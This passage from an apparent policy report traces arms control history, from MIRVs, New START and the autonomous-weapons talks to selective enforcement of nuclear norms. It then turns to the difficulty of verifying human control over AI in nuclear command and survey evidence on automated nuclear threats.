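MIRVs also damaged strategic stability. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, 100 missiles can destroy at most 50 silos, so the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, the same 100 missiles can threaten 500 silos. Each side then has more reason to fear a first strike and to launch before one arrives.

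The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs, but each proposed terms that the other would refuse. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but only with inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always rejected. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a nose cone. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not flight tests, which would have let it catch up in the technology. The Pentagon also did not want to give up a lead of several years. It justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but kept them after the 1972 treaty limited those defences to a token size.

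Delay made the problem worse. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to announce arms talks in August 1968, days after the first American MIRV test. President Lyndon Johnson called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not open until November 1969. By then the tests were well advanced, and the United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970. Henry Kissinger, who had run the policy as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. The two countries did not sign START I, the first treaty in force to reduce warheads, until 1991, when each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

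Consent did secure some lasting limits. Both sides broadly respected the launcher caps, even after the agreement expired in 1977, and the treaty on missile defence lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A General Assembly vote could not have stopped MIRVs, but a joint halt to flight tests in 1968 or 1969 might have, because each side could observe the other's tests. The two critical states would have had to act sooner, before either had a finished weapon to protect.

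### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest modern case is the talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have held them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. This makes agreement far harder to reach than in SALT, which involved only two governments.

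The early meetings were informal. A group of government experts took over in 2017, agreed eleven non-binding principles in 2019, and later began drafting elements of a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group adopted a text by consensus in September 2026 and that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called it an important step. The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

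Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that governments never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

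Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank.

| Time | What the draft would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
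| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text in the last ninety minutes. Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the account comes from corridor talk among delegates. Rauf also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. The American role is less clear, because Løvold describes the United States as chipping away at the text alongside Russia but doesn't attribute any particular deletion to it. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, while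 Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. Only then will governments decide, again by consensus, whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward. He has a point, since the group's task has grown from listing elements of an instrument to writing one, and Russia and the United States have agreed to take part. But treaty supporters made all the large concessions and got no promise to negotiate.

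Weapons development continued during the talks. According to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that some forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet widely. A ban in 2014 would mostly have required armies to give up plans, but by 2028 it may require some of them to give up equipment they rely on, and their governments can block it.

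### What the majority could do instead

No single state can block a vote in the General Assembly, and large majorities there have backed work on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed in the First Committee by 164 votes to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against, according to the United Nations. The vote was 161 to 3 the next year (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 to 5 in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the latest text (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). By comparison, Resolution 80/23 won only 118 votes.

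These counts give little support to the fear that lopsided votes make opponents more resistant. The number of opponents in committee fell from five to three, then returned to five. But the votes have not won over the main opponents either. Support was very high from the start and has hardly changed in four years, so the majority had few governments left to persuade beyond those whose agreement mattered most.

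The resolutions have also changed less than one would expect from the number of states that voted for them. The 2024 text opened talks in New York to all states, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 text, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), asked the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The majority thus sent the question back to the forum where Russia could block it, which Russia did a year later.

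The UN General Assembly could have started its own treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly ready to negotiate outside the CCW if talks there stay blocked, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get a stronger text, but the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters of a rule on nuclear command would face the same choice with less to gain, because only nine states have the systems it would cover.

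### New START and the limits of consent

New START had nearly everything that advocates of waiting want in an agreement. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010 after direct negotiations, the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and, unlike SALT I, also limited warheads, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and both met the weapons limits by the 2018 deadline.

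New START lasted only fifteen years. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing, citing Western military support for Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). More negotiation over the treaty's wording could not have resolved that objection.

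New START's limits held for a while after Russia suspended its participation. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the US government assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale after the suspension. When Donald Trump called the treaty "grossly violated" on the day it expired, he could have meant the inspections and data exchanges, which Russia had stopped. Russia's restraint without inspections supports the case for consent, but Russia may simply not have wanted to pay for more warheads during a war.

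In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told the New York Times in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires," and said he would make a better agreement, probably including other countries (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The treaty ended on 5 February without an agreement to keep its limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated it for the United States, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to put more warheads on existing missiles (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

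No binding limit has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal under which Russia and the United States would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. If the deal existed, it produced no known text. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

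In Shenzhen in November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which is the nearest thing to a follow-up. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that these three countries, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

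The states whose consent matters have also changed. In 2010 the United States and Russia were enough. The United States now wants China in any new agreement because China's arsenal is growing, but China has always rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. There is one small sign of movement. The Arms Control Association noticed that when Xi restated China's support for complete disarmament before the Shenzhen meeting, he left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any arms control. The omission could reflect a new position or just a short statement.

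### What waiting would secure for nuclear command

If the nuclear-armed states wrote the text themselves, their military commands could probably carry it out, and the states might keep observing it through a dispute, as Russia seems to have done with New START's limits. A large enough dispute could still end it. A fixed term would also give every later government a date on which to let it lapse.

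It would probably also leave out the systems in which those states are competing, as SALT I left out MIRVs. Software for warning and for advising leaders is the nearest equivalent to MIRVs, since each side may hope to lead in it and satellites cannot detect it. The nine nuclear-armed states could agree on the launch decision fairly soon, so they have little reason to wait until they have defined everything else.

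The risk of lock-in makes waiting more harmful for warning and advice, but governments can reduce that risk without a complete definition of human control. The nuclear-armed states, or even two of them, could agree that for a fixed period no single program would process both of the sources that confirm an attack. This rule would be narrow and temporary, much like the halt in flight tests that Washington and Moscow did not agree on in time. The states would have to accept it before any of them had built its warning system around such a program.

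## What happens when rules are applied selectively

If the United States and Russia agreed to keep their sources of missile warning separate, the other seven nuclear-armed states could still merge theirs. That would be unequal but not unfair, because an agreement binds only the states that make it. It would become unfair if the United States treated the rule as a general standard and denounced China, but not Britain, for merging its sources when both had done so.

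Selective application means holding some states to a rule while excusing others in similar cases. Much depends on which cases count as similar, and different treatment for a good reason is not a double standard. In the published record of a panel of international lawyers, Havn and Labuda suggest asking whether governments are treating similar situations differently and, if so, whether they have a valid reason.

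Governments often accuse each other of double standards. In *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards*, Lewis (2025) drew on more than 900 such accusations made in the UN General Assembly between 2000 and 2024. He doesn't judge whether they were true, but warns against assuming that all of them are tactical, because some point to real flaws in how institutions work.

States apply a rule selectively when they respond to one breach but ignore a similar one. North Korea violated the norm against nuclear testing, and *House of Cards?* (Williams and Horschig, 2024), a study of nuclear norms, recounts that the UN Security Council responded with nearly a dozen sets of sanctions. The Council would have acted selectively if it had ignored a similar test by a friend of its permanent members. A treaty that openly gives states different duties is not selective in this sense. The NPT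 lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids its other members to acquire them, but every member accepted those terms by joining.

Disputes over what a rule means are hard to tell apart from selective application. Russia and the United States disagree about what violates the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and some people argue that an explosion too small to measure is not a test. A government can hold that view honestly, but it is applying the rule selectively if it allows itself such explosions and condemns a rival for them.

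### The nuclear bargain

The NPT rests on an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in Article VI all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Most of that work falls to the five members that have the weapons. Williams and Horschig estimate that nuclear arsenals have shrunk by about 88% since the height of the Cold War. But Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) cites a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the number of deployed warheads rose in 2025. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the five had even mild requests for more openness about their arsenals removed from the draft, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Kimball thinks none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article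 VI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is enforced selectively. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the members without nuclear weapons, and the Security Council can punish those that cheat. Nobody inspects progress on disarmament under Article VI, and the five nuclear-armed members, which have the most to do under that article, can each veto any action by the Council.

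### The exception for India

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion, breaking promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which coordinates their rules on nuclear trade. In 1992 the group decided that countries other than the five NPT nuclear-weapon states could buy most nuclear goods only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India would not open its weapons plants, so the rule shut it out of the market.

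On 6 September 2008, after a three-year American campaign, the group's 45 members waived the rule for India alone. The text, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), allows sales for use in Indian civilian facilities under inspection. It also lists India's commitments to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.

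Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland had jointly proposed amendments that August (Varadarajan, 2008, *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*). They wanted to end nuclear trade if India conducted another nuclear test, and to ban sales of the enrichment and reprocessing technologies that can produce bomb material. India refused both conditions, and the final text contains neither, though it asks for restraint in sensitive exports. Members must meet if one of them thinks they need to consult, but the group decides by consensus, so a single member could block a decision to cut India off.

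The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement* (2008) records adoption by consensus, but several members were unhappy. According to Varadarajan, Japan and five of the six objectors expressed discomfort at the meeting, and China asked for "balance". The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that one diplomat commented "NPT RIP?" afterwards.

Pakistan and Israel, much like India, had nuclear weapons, were outside the NPT and kept facilities closed to inspectors. One defensible reason to treat Pakistan differently was that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but that reason does not apply to Israel. The group could have set conditions that any country outside the treaty might meet. Instead it wrote an exception for India alone, which makes the charge of selectivity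 hard to rebut.

### What other states did afterwards

Complaints about the waiver are easier to find than changes in behaviour that it caused. The best candidate is China's reactor trade with Pakistan. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it agreed not to export reactors to Pakistan beyond those covered by earlier contracts, but by 2010 it was preparing to supply more. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China had gone along with the Indian waiver while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination". Chinese companies have kept building in Pakistan. Builders poured the first concrete for another reactor, Chashma 5, in December 2024, and Chinese credit covers most of its estimated $4.8 billion cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*.

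But China might have sold the reactors anyway. It had signed contracts for Pakistan's first two Chashma reactors in 1990 and 2000, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. It also defended the later sales by arguing that an agreement from before 2004 covered them, not by pointing to India. Most NSG members considered the sales inconsistent with China's commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The waiver probably made it harder for those members to object, since they had just made an exception themselves, but the evidence that it caused the sales is weak.

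According to Sood's *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, the waiver also encouraged India to seek membership of four export control groups, including the NSG itself. When the NSG met in Seoul in 2016, China and 11 other countries wanted to discuss criteria for all nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and India's bid stalled. In *The NSG after Seoul*, Akram (2016) calls this approach fair and equitable, though as a former Pakistani ambassador he had an interest in the outcome. China's rivalry with India could explain its position just as well as a concern for equal treatment.

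The collapse the diplomat joked about did not happen. No member left the NPT between the waiver and the 2026 review conference, and no additional state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons in that time. Tellis (2023) concludes that the non-proliferation regime survived the deal. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the deal did lasting damage to global norms through double standards and contributed to an arms race between India and Pakistan. According to SIPRI, India had no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 and twelve a year later. But this increase came seventeen years after the waiver, and India and Pakistan had fought in May 2025, so it is weak evidence of the deal's effects.

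The governments and publics that now talk about acquiring nuclear weapons are mostly worried about enemies and unreliable allies. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said his country would need a weapon if Iran built one. Williams and Horschig cite a poll in which 71% of South Koreans, who live next to North Korea, supported a national nuclear arsenal. *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?* (Hultman, Andersson Sundén and Norris, 2026) connects similar talk in Europe, including a hint from Poland's prime minister, with weakening security guarantees. Resentment of unfair exceptions does not seem to be the source of these ideas, though it may make them easier to defend.

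### Israel and Iran

Israel never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons, which it neither confirms nor denies having. Iran did join and must accept inspections. The two cases differ under treaty law, but they look much more alike under the wider norm that no more states should get nuclear weapons. By that norm, the United States has been highly selective, since it has sanctioned and bombed Iran while giving Israel military aid.

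The attacks on Iran are a clearer example. At the 2026 review conference, according to Kimball, the United States wanted text about Iran's nuclear ambitions but none condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian sites under inspection. Yet it has criticised Russia for endangering the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Both the power station and the Iranian enrichment plant were civilian sites under IAEA inspection, even if Washington might argue that they are not comparable.

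Russia protects its own partners. According to Chatham House, it pushed to delete text on North Korea's weapons programme from the same draft, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country. Iran has complained about double standards for decades, but it was still a member of the treaty at the 2026 conference. Sanctions, war and the wish for a deterrent are more obvious causes of Iran's nuclear choices than unfair treatment.

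### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Iraq was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons in war. But many governments feared an Iranian victory more than they objected to the gas. In May 1988, the Security Council passed a resolution condemning the use of chemical weapons, but it asked both sides to refrain and imposed no penalty. Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), a post on a political science blog, describes the reaction as "tepid" compared with the response to Syria a generation later.

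This case is better evidence than the Indian waiver that selective enforcement can change behaviour. In 1998 Iran acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability late in the war, and blamed the Security Council's inaction. The Council had left the victim unprotected, so Iran sought the means to retaliate. Iran said it had ended the programme after the war, and it joined the new treaty banning chemical weapons.

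The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and its own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out inspections. The weak response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons had exposed the limits of the earlier ban on use, but the end of the Cold War also mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest arsenals, already wanted fewer chemical weapons and had agreed in 1990 to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks.

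In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and others threatened to strike the Syrian government but did not. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, a master's thesis from 2014, attributes this success both to a powerful state that could credibly threaten force but chose to hold back and to the convention's procedures for inspection and disarmament.

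The success was incomplete, as Syrian forces used chlorine and sarin again in later years, and the United States did strike in 2017 and 2018. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators believed the norm had survived, even though the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta and prosecutions seemed unlikely. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) disagrees, saying the ban is "eroding fast".

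The disagreement is partly about what it means for a norm to survive. The norm against chemical weapons did not stop Syria from using gas. But Syria denied the attacks, and governments that defended it disputed the evidence without claiming it had a right to use such weapons. By then, a treaty, inspectors and stockpile destruction also supported the norm. The largest military powers lost little by giving up gas because they had other ways to win battles and deter attack.

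### When disputes weaken a norm

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, explain why a denial like Syria's can leave a norm intact. They distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Governments that argue about application still accept that the norm exists, and the argument often makes it more precise. A norm starts to decay when states question the obligation itself, break it often, and no longer describe the breaches as such.

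A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), tests the idea on six cases. Four are modern, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling. The other two concern practices that governments once accepted, the transatlantic slave trade and privateering (attacks on enemy trade by private ships under government licence). Norms weakened when challengers attacked their core claims, and usually survived disputes over application that did not become permanent. In the modern cases, governments moved from arguing about application to attacking the norm when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' power mattered more. In the whaling case, Japan argued for years over exceptions to the moratorium, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

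Unfair application therefore matters mainly because resentment can build up until states reject the rule. The Indian waiver hasn't led to that. China argued that the rule permitted its reactor sales, which is still an argument about how the rule applies.

Williams and Horschig are more worried about how norms affect each other. They examine the norms against the spread, use and testing of nuclear weapons, and find all three widely supported but increasingly contested. In their view, a serious failure of one norm could set off a "reverse cascade" in which the others weaken too. They judge each norm by how widely states accept it, how well they comply, whether they build it into laws and institutions, and how they respond to violations. Those responses are uneven. Few governments outside the West publicly criticised Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, and the ban treaty's members did not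 name Russia at their first meeting, though their treaty forbids such threats.

Williams and Horschig's fear of a cascade is open to challenge. *The stability of the nuclear nonproliferation norm*, an earlier article, treats the Indian deal as a violation that left the core of the norm intact because fifty years of diplomacy had supported the norm. Hultman and colleagues cite research suggesting that links between norms protect them, since a challenge to one can draw support from a larger group. Williams and Horschig accept that the links are also a strength. So far events fit the more optimistic view. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 and New START ended in 2026, but neither has led to openly declared nuclear tests. A larger shock, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, could still set off a cascade.

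The scoring method does not account for selective application of the rules. It excludes disarmament because disarmament is not a consistent practice and no nuclear-armed state champions it. Those reasons are fair, but the exclusion means that the nuclear-armed states' neglect of disarmament cannot lower the score for nonproliferation, the part of the NPT bargain they enforce.

### Selectivity over AI in nuclear command

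A norm on human control of NC3 has much less support than the ban on chemical weapons had in 2013. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* points out that even the older rules among nuclear-armed states have had less sustained political attention than non-proliferation, partly because most other countries want to end deterrence rather than manage it.

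The United States, Britain, France and India have affirmed human control in their own words but declined to support a common text. This approach makes it easy for a government to judge itself by its own narrow promise and its rivals by a broader one, even though the approach is not selective in itself.

The risk that states will press rivals but not allies is still mostly hypothetical. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made. It was fair to leave out Britain and France, but Israel has not made the promise, and there is no known public American request for it to do so. The selectivity would be clearer if the United States criticised an automated Chinese warning system but said nothing about a similar British or Israeli one. Non-nuclear states could be selective too, for instance by criticising American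 software and ignoring Russia's Perimeter.

Governments have already left India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea out of some of their work on AI in nuclear decision-making, notably at the NPT conferences and perhaps in Resolution 80/23's request for published policies. The exclusion at the NPT conferences follows from the treaty's membership, so it reflects an open difference in duties. Governments would be applying rules selectively if they had a general rule and excused one of the four for conduct they condemned in others.

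Norms on AI in nuclear decision-making do not yet include an exception for a named state, like the Indian waiver, but one is possible. India or Pakistan might ask for more freedom to automate early warning because missiles between them would take only a few minutes to arrive. If other governments agreed, they would do better to define the exception by warning time than by country.

So far, no nuclear-armed state has argued that machines should make launch decisions, which is a good sign by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's reasoning. Russia's complaint that outsiders are defining the rule without its involvement is more worrying, because in the modern cases such complaints about procedure came before attacks on the norm itself.

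### When uneven rules still reduce danger

An unevenly applied rule may still be better than none. Afronomicslaw's *Some Reflections on Recent Developments on Double Standards and Selectivity* makes this point about war crimes trials. Failing to prosecute one offender does not make it wrong to prosecute another, though people lose trust in the court. Chatham House notes that, despite the unfairness of the NPT, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

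Some invented figures show what the argument depends on. Suppose that automation gives each of the nine nuclear-armed states a 0.1% chance per year of launching by mistake, or about 0.9% in total. A rule that halves the risk in the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and ignores the other four would lower the total to:

(5 × 0.05%) + (4 × 0.1%) = 0.65%

The gain disappears only if leaving out the four states worsens their behavior enough to raise their own risk by more than 62.5%. Real risks are not equal, and short missile flight times in South Asia might give India and Pakistan a large share of the total. Leaving them out would then make the rule less useful, but still not harmful.

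The calculation assumes that one state's restraint does not depend on another's, which is reasonable for the launch decision. An American officer who catches a false alarm prevents a mistaken American launch whether or not Pakistan has a similar officer, and the United States loses little by keeping its own.

Selective application is less reasonable for limits on faster warning software. If China believed the United States was excusing an ally from such limits, it might expect to have less time than its opponents in a crisis and abandon its own restraint. Poland and Finland similarly left the mine ban because they feared a neighbour that had never joined. Just Security's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) attributes the past success of non-proliferation partly to unity among the nuclear-weapon states and to members' belief that the treaty made them safer. Limits on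 warning software would need similar support, but the United States, Russia and China are now much less united.

Drafters can easily avoid one source of unfairness by applying a text to "any state that has nuclear weapons". This wording covers all nine nuclear-armed states and leaves open whether India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are entitled to their weapons. Israel might still refuse to sign, since signing could amount to admitting that it has nuclear weapons, but the signatories would not have exempted it.

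## Whether anyone could tell if the norm were broken

Even if a text covered all nine nuclear-armed states, each would still wonder whether the other eight were keeping it. States usually verify each other's commitments by starting with things that outsiders can count. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on advanced AI. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Nobody could draw up a similar list of the places where a person, rather than software, makes a nuclear decision.

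### What an inspector could see

Cold War arms control dealt with objects large enough to photograph from space, such as silos and submarines under construction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that AI gives inspectors nothing comparable to look at, because engineers work on it indoors and a computer's casing does not reveal its program. An inspector would have to read the code running on the machine, and a party determined to cheat could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

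In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) find no AI equivalent of the measurement that inspectors relied on under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Experts from either country could check such a measurement against an objective standard. With AI, researchers can partly trace how a neural network produces its output, but not well enough to yield evidence that a rival's experts would have to accept.

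Human control is even harder to check than the presence of AI, because the same equipment can run with or without a person deciding. Suppose a warning console holds each alert until an officer confirms it, but has a setting that forwards unconfirmed alerts after ten seconds. A commander could turn on that setting without changing the officer, the desk or the program, and a technician could turn it off before a foreign delegation arrived.

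Secrecy would keep most delegations out anyway. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to expose cheating often reveals enough to help an attacker. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is an extreme case, since an inspector who learned how orders reach a submarine would also learn how to stop them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

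Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews an argument by Mauricio Baker that verification may be manageable if inspectors focus on hardware, especially advanced chips. This approach suits a treaty on the largest AI systems, because a data centre with many thousands of chips is hard to hide. It does little for nuclear command, because a filter for infrared signals might run on a few ordinary servers, and counting chips would not show who makes the decision.

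Cryptography might let a state prove what its software did without revealing how the software works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took 803 seconds on one high-end chip, which is almost half the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States, but a state could produce the proofs afterwards, and the methods will probably get faster. The greater difficulty is that a proof about a declared computer does not cover an undeclared one. It also cannot show that the officer who confirmed an alert had read it.

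The same literature review draws a more useful lesson from the 1987 missile treaty, that governments should make permitted and restricted systems easy to tell apart. Similarly, Kimball (2026) proposes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that AI used in early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. An inspector can trace a cable more easily than interpret a neural network, but the host country would have to show the inspector every cable and radio link, which few military commands would do.

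Governments could also check procedures and training instead of the technology. They would want to know how many officers are on shift, how long an officer has to question an alert, whether crews practise rejecting false alarms, and whether the command punishes people who stop an alert that turns out to be real. Procedures leave more traces than a software setting because hundreds of people have to learn them from manuals, courses and exercises. Some of those people talk, defect or use radios that foreign intelligence services monitor. But a crew can follow a procedure without exercising any judgement. Officers who have pressed "confirm" in a thousand drills may press it out of habit when an alert is real, and a delegation watching a drill could see that they followed the procedure but not whether they were using judgement.

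### Reasons to break the promise

The need for checking depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike has an obvious motive to automate retaliation, since its threat to retaliate won't deter an attacker if nobody would be left to give the order. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued for this reason that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Few specialists share their view.

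People may be less firm under pressure. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a repost of a magazine article by Ross Andersen, describes a wargame run by political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider. Players who feared a total breakdown of command sometimes delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. Others, with "surprising regularity", wanted an algorithm to decide on a counterstrike. The game was short and stressful by design, and the players seldom explained how their automation would work. A real government could hardly build such a system during a crisis, so the danger is that it would build one beforehand.

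AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues the opposite, that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. On this account, Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024 because neither would ever have considered automating the launch decision. The argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to survive long enough to decide, but weaker for those who expect to die in the first minutes of an attack. Yet even the Soviet planners of Perimeter, who had that fear, rejected a version without a crew.

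Automating the decision to launch might also make nuclear threats more credible. A leader's threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024.

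Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They gave their views, then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. This threat had two forms, one in which Putin kept the final decision and one in which an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. Members of the public saw one form, chosen at random, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

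| Sample | Effect of automation on the estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Up about 12 percentage points | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Up | No statistically significant change |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant change, at about 39% for both forms | Down about 9 percentage points |

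In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11% of those who read the other version. The public also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely with automation, but the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Oddly, MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

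The effects are moderate, and they come from a survey in one country about a hypothetical crisis. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, whereas in a real crisis they would have to guess whether he had given it. This removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting the target to believe it. The experiments measured how the target of a threat might react, which gives a leader a reason to automate but does not show that any leader would accept the risk of losing control.

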